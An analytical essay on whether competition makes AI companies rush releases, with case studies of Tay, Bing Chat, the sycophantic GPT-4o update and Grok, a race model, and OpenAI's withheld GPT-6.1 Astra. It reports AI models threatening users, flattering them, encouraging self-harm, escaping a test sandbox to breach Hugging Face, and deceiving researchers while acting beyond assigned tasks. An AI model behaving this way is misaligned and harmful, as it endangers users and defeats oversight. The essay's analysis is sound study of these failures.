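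Microsoft had prepared for abuse of Tay. Its *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) describes extensive filtering, studies with different groups of users, and stress tests. But the stress tests were meant to make talking to Tay a positive experience, so most testers may have been friendly. Microsoft blames a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness it had overlooked, but it doesn't name the weakness. Many of the offensive tweets came from users telling Tay to repeat a sentence, which it would do. A tester could have found that in a minute, so a longer testing period would have helped only if someone had thought of trying it.

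The incident was short because Tay's tweets were public. Microsoft deleted some of them and withdrew the chatbot. A week later it accidentally put Tay back online during a test, and Tay posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police. Microsoft withdrew it again and released a different chatbot, Zo, in December.

Microsoft's apology for its chatbot Tay gives no sign that the company rushed the release. That doesn't prove Microsoft took enough time, since a company that had rushed would be unlikely to admit it in an apology. Microsoft already had a chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with about 40 million users, and that success may have made it overconfident. The known facts make it more likely that Microsoft left out a test than that it cut one short.

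### Bing Chat, February 2023

Microsoft introduced a chatbot for its search engine Bing on 7 February 2023, according to CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. It was built on OpenAI technology and was at first available only to a test group, which soon grew to about a million people.

In long conversations, the chatbot sometimes became abusive. GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) reports that the chatbot called the Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien ugly, short and overweight, then compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. *Bing Unbound* quotes a threat to expose a user's personal information and ruin their chances of getting a job or a degree. In the most famous conversation, the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he didn't love his wife. Those messages were disturbing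 but not toxic in the sense used here.

The Bing chatbot's training in how to behave failed over many turns. After the first week, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that replies could go wrong in sessions of 15 or more questions. Very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and it sometimes adopted the user's tone. Adopting the user's tone resembles the imitation found in base models.

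Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited sessions to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* defines a turn as one question and its reply. The limit kept conversations well below 15 questions and did not require retraining the model. Microsoft then relaxed it in steps. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reports an increase to 15 turns per session, the length at which the trouble had started. Presumably other safeguards had improved by then.

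Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that there had been a handful of bad conversations among a million testers. But a count of published complaints doesn't measure the failure rate. In Microsoft's data, about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If each of a million testers had held one conversation, about 10,000 conversations would have been that long, and outsiders don't know how many turned hostile.

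The strongest evidence of haste is a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report, which TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* summarises. OpenAI had reportedly told Microsoft to slow down because a model without enough training could give users strange replies. If this is true, Microsoft launched sooner by skipping a step meant to reduce the kind of fault that then appeared. Microsoft declined to comment on what it called rumours. The report relies on unnamed sources, and any from OpenAI's side had a reason to blame Microsoft because OpenAI had a competing chatbot.

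*In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times article reprinted by Communications Today, gives more indirect evidence. The few remaining members of a Microsoft ethics team joined daily meetings with the Bing team as it raced to launch. Microsoft's ethicists documented concerns about false information, dependence on the chatbot and people mistaking it for a human, but none about insults, so giving them more time might not have prevented the insults.

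The article also quotes an email that the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote in March, a month after Bing Chat launched. He called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things that could be fixed later. The email shows how one executive weighed speed against caution, but not why Microsoft launched Bing Chat when it did.

Microsoft rejects the accusation. Natasha Crampton, its head of responsible AI, said that experts from across the company had worked on Bing. Mehdi argued that laboratory tests can't find every problem, and that Microsoft hadn't expected people to have hours-long, personal conversations with a search engine. That is a reasonable defence of testing with real users, but a less convincing excuse for this fault, because a tester can ask 15 questions in less than an hour. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, acknowledged that a company that tries to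 anticipate everything may lose to its competitors, but he still considered the release irresponsible at that scale.

A critic suggests in beSpacific's *What did they know, and when did they know it?* that Microsoft knew about the behaviour in November 2022. The suggestion is based on a tip from a Twitter user. If it's correct, Microsoft had time to find the fault but launched before fixing it. More testing would not have helped in that case, but a delay could have.

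### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT wrote.

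Those affirmations count as toxic output because they encourage self-harm, but most of the flattery doesn't. Toxicity tests would have missed nearly all of it, because they look for hostile or obscene language and these replies were warm and polite. OpenAI's other safety tests wouldn't have helped much either. The ones that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and a sycophantic model can harm a user who means well.

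OpenAI attributes the fault to several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward that the model received in reinforcement learning. In simplified form,

total reward = w × primary reward + (1 − w) × user rating

Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer gets 0.9 from the primary reward and 0.5 from users, while a flattering answer gets 0.5 and 0.9.

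| Weight of the primary reward (w) | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

With the lower weight, training favours flattery, even though neither answer has changed. The numbers are invented, but OpenAI believes its changes had a similar effect, together weakening the primary reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* criticises the choice for putting immediate gratification ahead of the user's interests.

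The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it before launch liked it. They were also more likely to return every day, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal channel to discuss it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have settled the matter, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

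Users complained almost immediately. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, 27 April, and on Monday started a rollback that took about 24 hours. The update was in use for about five days.

GPT-4o remained sycophantic after OpenAI withdrew the April update. OpenAI went back to a version from late March to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. OpenAI didn't replace GPT-4o with a less flattering default model until August, more than four months after the March update. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases aren't limited to the five days in April, and it isn't clear from the count how many were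 caused by sycophancy.

The evidence of haste is weak. OpenAI carried out its usual checks, and neither its own account nor the investigation mentions a deadline. OpenAI was already working on a sycophancy test, so a few weeks' delay might have prevented the launch. But the New York Times describes pressure to get more people to use ChatGPT more often, which could have led to the same decision on a slower schedule.

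Haste is easier to see in the rollout. OpenAI expanded the update from a small trial to all users in about a day, and only then spent two days monitoring the results. As in the exposure model, keeping the update to a small share of users over that weekend would have exposed far fewer people to the flattery, but it would not have fixed the fault.

OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when user ratings look good. It also planned an early test phase for volunteers.

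### Grok, from May 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public replies on X. xAI blamed a software update from the night before, not the language model itself. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update accidentally brought back old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The faulty version ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. xAI removed the old code, rebuilt the system around it and published the new system prompt.

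An output filter should have caught Grok's open praise of Hitler. On the day of the incident, xAI said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), which suggests that such a filter was missing or too weak. xAI also thanked X users for helping it find such problems quickly, so its own monitoring may have missed the posts.

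Grok had failed in a similar way two months earlier, in May, when it denied the Holocaust and kept bringing up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and published the prompt afterwards. Publishing it lets outsiders check the official instructions, but xAI said the July instructions came from another part of the software. A second employee could have reviewed either change in minutes, so haste isn't needed to explain either incident.

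One rival explanation does involve haste. Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* quotes Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, who thought the update was probably an early release of Grok 4. Musk planned to present that model the following evening, and Ringer said it didn't appear ready. Ringer was guessing from outside the company, and her explanation contradicts xAI's statement that the model wasn't at fault. xAI changed the instructions and tightened its filtering at about the same time, so the fact that the posts stopped doesn't show which explanation is right.

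Turkey banned Grok in July 2025 because it insulted the country's president. French prosecutors who were already investigating X extended their inquiry to Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes. They searched the company's Paris offices in February 2026 and summoned Musk to a hearing in April, which he didn't attend.

In December 2025, Grok's image tool became available to all users, and many of them had it undress real women and children in photos or place them in sexual poses. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026, and British and EU regulators opened investigations. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that the tool had violated Canadian law. xAI restricted parts of the tool to paying customers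 and in July sued a user in South Carolina, the first such case, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under their consumer protection laws. Virginia accused the companies of removing standard safeguards to win users for a "lagging product", according to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" misused the tool. New Mexico then sued Musk personally and his companies, alleging that they had ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December.

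### Haste and other causes

One way to distinguish haste from other causes is to ask what would have prevented the failure. If a company cut short a useful test or a round of training, more time would have helped. If someone changed the model's instructions without a review, the company needed a rule requiring a second person to approve every change. If a test was missing, someone needed to think of it, and running it might then have taken only hours.

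More time for testing doesn't help if a company loosens its safeguards deliberately. In its court case, the state of Virginia cites instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent" and set few limits on sexual content. If the state is right, more testing would only have revealed behavior the company had already decided to allow. The company disputes the accusation, and the court has not yet ruled.

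Competition can still lead a company to loosen its safeguards deliberately. A company that is behind its rivals can try to catch up by launching sooner or by providing something they refuse to offer. Virginia notes that xAI advertised Grok from the start as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other chatbots reject. OpenAI's reliance on user ratings probably had more to do with keeping users than with saving time. Release pressure covers only the incentive to ship sooner, so a longer testing period would do little about either choice.

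The causes can also overlap. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in April 2025, perhaps because earlier deadlines had pushed that work aside. Nobody has published evidence of this, but outsiders would find it hard to detect. The available accounts are one-sided. Companies tend to blame a coordinated attack or old code, which spares their managers, while plaintiffs and former partners have reasons to blame the managers' motives.

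### Why incidents can't give a rate

These incidents can't show how often hurried releases fail, because quick releases that went well are not in the sample. Suppose that companies make 100 releases and ten of them lead to incidents, four after a hurried launch and six after a careful one. The failure rates then depend on how many releases were hurried in total:

| Hurried releases out of 100 | Failure rate, hurried | Failure rate, careful |
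|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 7.5% |
| 40 | 10% | 10% |
| 60 | 6.7% | 15% |

Every row covers the same ten incidents, but haste looks harmful in the first row, irrelevant in the second and helpful in the third.

A list of known incidents leaves out releases like Google's chatbot Bard. Google launched it about six weeks after Bing Chat, although two of the company's reviewers had recommended blocking the release, according to people who spoke to the New York Times. Bard caused no scandal over abusive replies comparable to Bing's. A fair comparison would have to include Bard and the many updates that caused no trouble and hardly anyone remembers.

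The sample also over-represents faults that are easy to see. Tay and Grok insulted people in public, and Bing Chat insulted a journalist. If a chatbot privately encourages a user to self-harm, the public may never find out. All four text incidents happened before August 2025, so they are weak evidence about the tests and filters that companies use now.

| Incident | What failed | Duration | Who noticed | First fix | Likeliest cause | Evidence of hurry |
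|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Filters and stress tests | 16 hours | Twitter users | Withdrawal | Missing test | None |
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Behaviour training in long chats | 10 days until the limit | Journalists and testers | Five turns per session | Haste, perhaps with a missing test | OpenAI's reported warning |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Launch review, which had no sycophancy test | About 5 days | Users | New system prompt, then rollback | Missing test and trust in user ratings | Weak, apart from the fast rollout |
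| Grok's posts, July 2025 | Control of instructions, output filter | 16 hours | Users of X | Chatbot disabled, filter tightened | Apparently unreviewed instruction change | An outsider's guess |
| Grok's images, from December 2025 | Limits on editing photos of real people | Months | Users and researchers | Partial limit to paying users | Deliberate loosening, according to Virginia | None |

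## Does competition make companies test less?

Competition probably shortened some of OpenAI's safety tests in 2024 and 2025. But those tests concerned catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, and nobody has shown that abusive replies became more common as a result. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held models back while competitors kept launching theirs, which doesn't fit well with the simple view that competition always makes companies rush releases.

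### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned that argument into mathematics. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions cost speed, so each team's score is

score = c − s

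The team with the highest score finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. The number e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With two companies, the expected payoff of each is

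payoff = P(it wins) × its safety + P(rival wins) × rival's safety × (1 − e)

Suppose that µ = 1 and e = 1, and that neither company knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one company then lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its payoff to 0.595 × 0.9 = 0.54. The other company has the same reason to cut, and they keep undercutting each other until both reach a safety level of 0.5. Moving to 0.4 or 0.6 would then lower a company's payoff from 0.25 to about 0.24, so neither moves, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Each company's payoff is now half what it was at complete safety, and the chance of a disaster is 50%.

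For n teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, the equilibrium is

s = µ / (e × n), or complete safety if this exceeds 1

Safety falls as the number of rivals grows, because a company bears the consequences of its lower safety only if it wins, and with many rivals it seldom wins. In the example, the safety level falls from 0.5 with two companies to 0.2 with five.

Knowledge changes the result. If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', it chooses

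s = x / (e × n − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1

so the weakest teams take the greatest risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the team in front always wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ. It has no reason to do so as long as

s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ / e

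The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ/e and no more. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, it chooses 0.3, and the chance of a disaster is 70%. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas give these chances of a disaster:

| Situation | Nobody knows any capability | Each company knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
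| Two companies, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two companies, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five companies, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Ignorance is the safest state in every row, which surprised the researchers. A higher µ also lowers the risk, because skill then matters more than skipped precautions. More competitors usually raise the risk, but they can lower it when companies know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of a disaster is 3.0% with two companies and 1.3% with five. In this case, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, and five companies are unlikely to all be weak.

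Some of these assumptions fit chatbot releases. Tests take time, and a company that launches early can win users before its rivals. Companies publish benchmark scores and can try each other's products, so the last column of the table is probably the most realistic. In that column, the danger comes from narrow leads, and leads do seem to be narrow. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models in the same week, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

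Other assumptions in the model fit chatbots badly. The model has a single winner, but a chatbot that comes out a month late can still find customers. The model also assumes a disaster for the whole industry, whereas an abusive reply harms the user who reads it, embarrasses one company, and may even help that company's rivals. A company therefore has more reason to be careful than the model implies if its reputation suffers, and less if users bear most of the harm. Finally, the model has only one kind of safety, but a real company can cut its tests for biological weapons and leave its toxicity tests alone.

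### Reports of shortened testing

The most detailed account of rushed safety testing concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the Sun Journal, reports that OpenAI's leaders set the launch date and testers then fit the checks for catastrophic risk into one week. Three people said members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

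A representative of the preparedness team, which ran these checks, said a week had been enough to complete them but was "not the best way to do it". The team had held rehearsals and booked human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that, if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

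If that is accurate, OpenAI ran the tests it had planned but left itself little time to consider the results. It had warned the advisers who review the results that their time would be limited. The public waited about three months after the launch to see the results, since OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) is dated 8 August.

The account doesn't connect the launch date to any rival, so it is evidence of a hurry but not of its cause. The tests dealt with dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, while a separate, older group at OpenAI worked on more ordinary harms such as racial bias. None of the people quoted said that group's work had been shortened.

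An April 2025 Financial Times report links shorter testing to competition more directly. It relied on eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, according to an Investing.com summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, writes that testing time fell from months to days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 had six months of testing and the newer o3 only days, and that the sources blamed OpenAI's wish to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. In Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, one source attributes the hurry to growing demand for the technology.

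METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publicly confirmed part of this. It wrote that it did one of its evaluations of o3 in a relatively short time and with only basic software around the model, according to All Global News' *OpenAI's o3 Model Faces Scrutiny Over Limited Safety Testing*.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. That is plausible for tests that can run in parallel, but less convincing for problems that people need time to discover. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) mentions that some concerns about GPT-4 emerged only after two months of testing.

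Former staff also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, which are versions of a model that it then trains further. OpenAI says these are nearly identical to the final models. But even harmless further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour, so the released version may be less safe than the checkpoint that passed the tests.

Together, these reports make it likely that rivals had some influence on OpenAI's schedule at that time. But unnamed people supplied most of the evidence, all of it concerns one company, and the tests they described were again about dangerous capabilities.

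### A missing system card and a clause about rivals

Three days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate card (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025).

The lack of a card for GPT-4.1 is weak evidence that OpenAI skipped tests, since it may have tested the model as usual and not written up the results. But programmers could build products on the model from the first day, and without a card they could not check whether it was more abusive than the model it replaced. If companies may decide which models need a card, a company in a hurry can save time by calling a model unimportant.

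OpenAI also has a written rule about what it may do if a competitor is careless. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, has included this rule since April 2025. It applies if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability, such as the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks, and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own safeguards in the same area, but only on the following conditions:

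- It has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did.
- It judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces the adjustment publicly.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to prove this.

OpenAI explains the last condition as a way "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". It would probably stop two companies with the same rule from weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because neither could use the rule to respond to a rival with stronger safeguards than its own. A careless third company could still lead both to weaken theirs. On the race model's scale, if the two companies had a safety level of 0.9 and a newcomer launched at 0.3, both could in principle drop to just above 0.3. They would first have to argue that this hardly increased the overall risk, which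 might be easy to claim once the newcomer had already increased it.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarises the rule in similar words. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, relay criticism of the rule and note that the same revision stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The wording may soon change, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, connects that decision with the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI described Astra's safeguards on 1 September, it still referred readers to the 2025 version.

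The current rule doesn't directly apply to toxic output, because it covers only the framework's tracked categories of severe harm, and hateful or harassing text isn't among them. OpenAI could relax its toxicity tests without invoking the clause or announcing the change.

Other commitments have also become softer or less certain. Anthropic softened its promise to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

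### Training a model to win an audience

Competition can also affect what a company trains its model to do. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two open-weight models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, compete for simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o mini played 20 people with different personalities, who commented on two versions of each text and chose the one they preferred.

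El and Zou then trained each model on the winning versions. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for harmful content. The table gives the share it flagged before training and after training with text feedback.

| Harmful content | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
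| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's rate of disinformation on social media, which fell by 29%, while Qwen's almost tripled. In one post about a bombing, the trained Qwen model raised the number of deaths from 78 to 80.

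El and Zou's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. One method gained 6.3 percentage points in head-to-head contests and raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The other gained 5.9 points and raised misrepresentation by 14.0%.

Only the last row of the table covers anything close to toxic output, and the changes there are tiny. With 1,024 test articles, Llama's increase from 0.98% to 1.37% is about four more posts, which could easily be due to chance.

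*Moloch's Bargain* also doesn't test the effect of launching early, because El and Zou changed what the models were rewarded for, not how long they were tested. A company could spend a year on this kind of training and get the same result. The experiment is closer to OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings before the sycophantic GPT-4o update. It supports the idea that competition for users can make a model worse.

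### Delayed and withheld models

If competition always won, companies would not hold back finished or nearly finished models. They have done so several times.

| Model | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Second postponement, with no new date | More safety tests and a review of high-risk areas |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Slower training and a later release | Cyber misuse and unauthorised actions by the model |
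| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No release | Failure to follow instructions, deception and actions beyond its task |
| New frontier models from Anthropic, November 2026 | No general release for now | Misuse filters that need to improve |

OpenAI postponed its open-weight model hours after the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K2, a large model that reportedly beat GPT-4.1 on complex tasks, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. Altman pointed out that the company could not take the model's parameters back once they were public. A strong rival can give a company reason to launch sooner or to wait, because releasing a model that looks weak beside the competition does the company little good. Aidan Clark, who led the project, said that OpenAI wanted to be proud of the model "along every axis", which could include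 quality as well as safety.

OpenAI gave up more to delay GPT-6 Astra. In July 2026 the company disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Astra was not involved, but early evidence suggested it might be capable of serious cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the company's latest models and a longer pause for its largest planned training run. The new monitoring increased the computing needed for the work it covered by roughly 20%. The large run resumed on 28 August, and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

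OpenAI used the time mainly to train Astra to refuse help with cyberattacks and to respect limits on its actions. In one set of tests where users tried to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement in safety, but it doesn't address insults or threats.

OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that during internal tests the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and done things outside its assigned tasks.

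Outside researchers mostly welcomed the decision. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's in London said the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI accepted a large commercial loss to avoid a small risk or avoided a scandal that would have cost it more.

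Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced his company's pause in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The pause covers general release and is due to end when the company's misuse filters have improved.

These decisions show that competition doesn't always override safety, but they are compatible with a weaker version of the race argument. In the race model, a company with a comfortable lead chooses a higher level of safety than one whose rivals are close behind. OpenAI had released three other GPT-6 models in September 2026, so it still had plenty to sell when it withheld an upgrade. A company with a single, outdated product might have decided differently.

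OpenAI seems to believe that competition affects safety. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for joint action by the leading developers and for government measures "that shift incentives", so that safety can keep pace with capabilities. OpenAI would have little reason to ask for this if it thought competition had no effect, unless it hoped that new rules would slow its rivals down.

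None of the four decisions was about toxic output. The extra weeks might have given OpenAI's toxicity testers more time with Astra, or the testers might have had to help with the cyber tests. The delays are evidence that companies will sometimes wait, but they don't show that any company would wait because its model was too abusive.

### Customers, courts and disclosure laws

Customers are probably a stronger check on openly abusive output than on catastrophic risks. A shop will notice if its chatbot insults someone, and can switch to another supplier. It would never notice that the developer had spent one week instead of six months on tests for biological weapons risks. A company that wants to save time therefore has good commercial reasons to cut its toxicity tests last.

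But customers don't always reward the safer product. Early users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o, and xAI advertised Grok's willingness to answer what other chatbots refuse. In El and Zou's study, real people compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred those from the trained Llama model 56.2% of the time (520 of 925 cases), even though that model misrepresented products slightly more often. Safeguards can also annoy customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks would sometimes slow down or stop legitimate work.

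Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm that would otherwise fall on its users. El and Zou point out that companies may be held accountable for social harm only when a court finds them liable, which takes time. Virginia and Oregon, for example, sued over Grok's image tool almost a year after it opened to all users. A manager deciding this week whether to launch may not worry much about a judgment several years away. Still, the suits against Musk's companies and Oregon's case against OpenAI are a warning to other companies, and the evidence companies must produce in court could reveal how long they tested.

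Disclosure laws work faster but cover less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, follow it, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million, which is less than an average day's revenue for any company above the threshold.

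The two laws target catastrophic risks. They don't require a company to publish how often its models write hateful or threatening text, and they set no minimum testing period. An abusive chatbot reply would not normally count as a reportable incident. OpenAI (2026) wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice. The framework lists cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control as risks, but not toxic output.

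California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots, which offer users something like a friendship, to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. It does not require one for insults or hate.

The disclosure laws could still help indirectly. A company that publishes a testing procedure in California and then skips part of it can get into legal trouble, which makes it riskier to cut tests for an early launch. Whistleblower protection may matter even more for research on this subject, because the people who described the GPT-4o tests insisted on anonymity for fear of retaliation. But the protection mainly applies to warnings about catastrophic risk, so an employee who complained about rushed toxicity tests might not be covered.

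### How to test the causal claim

Rushing to compete increases toxic output only if it makes companies skip tests or fixes that would have reduced it. The reports from 2024 and 2025 are reasonable evidence that OpenAI shortened some tests and that rivals were part of the reason. The delays of 2026 don't contradict this, because a company can delay a launch for safety and still test less than it would without rivals. For example, it might plan two months of testing instead of six because of competition, then add a month when the results are alarming.

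Comparing the number of known delays with the number of known shortened tests doesn't help much either, because companies announce delays, which make them look responsible, while the public learns of shortened tests only if someone reveals them.

The link between competition and testing for toxic output is a guess. Companies may have cut toxicity tests less than tests that need experts, because many toxicity tests are automated. If rushing does increase toxic output, the increase is most likely to appear in less common languages and in conversations with people in crisis, where human reviewers are hardest to replace.

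A proper study would need the same data for many releases: how many days the company tested and for what, whether a rival had just launched, and how many toxic replies per million, by one fixed definition, reached users before and after the release. Researchers could then estimate

log(rate after release / rate before) = a + b × log(days of testing) + other differences between releases

A value of b = −0.5, for example, would mean that halving the testing time raises the rate of toxic output by about 41%.

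The main difficulty is that companies test longer when a model worries them, as OpenAI did with Astra, so long testing could accompany high failure rates even if every extra day helped. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by studying rivals' surprise launches. Such a launch may push a company to hurry but can't change how safe its own model already was. Researchers would also need to account for the launch's other effects, such as a change in who uses the chatbot.

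The study would need many releases. Suppose the change in the toxic rate varies by about a factor of two from one release to the next for reasons unrelated to testing (a standard deviation of log 2). Researchers would need about 16 hurried and 16 careful releases to have an 80% chance of detecting that hurried releases double the rate. They would need about 227 of each to detect a 20% increase, which is more than the large developers are likely to produce in several years.

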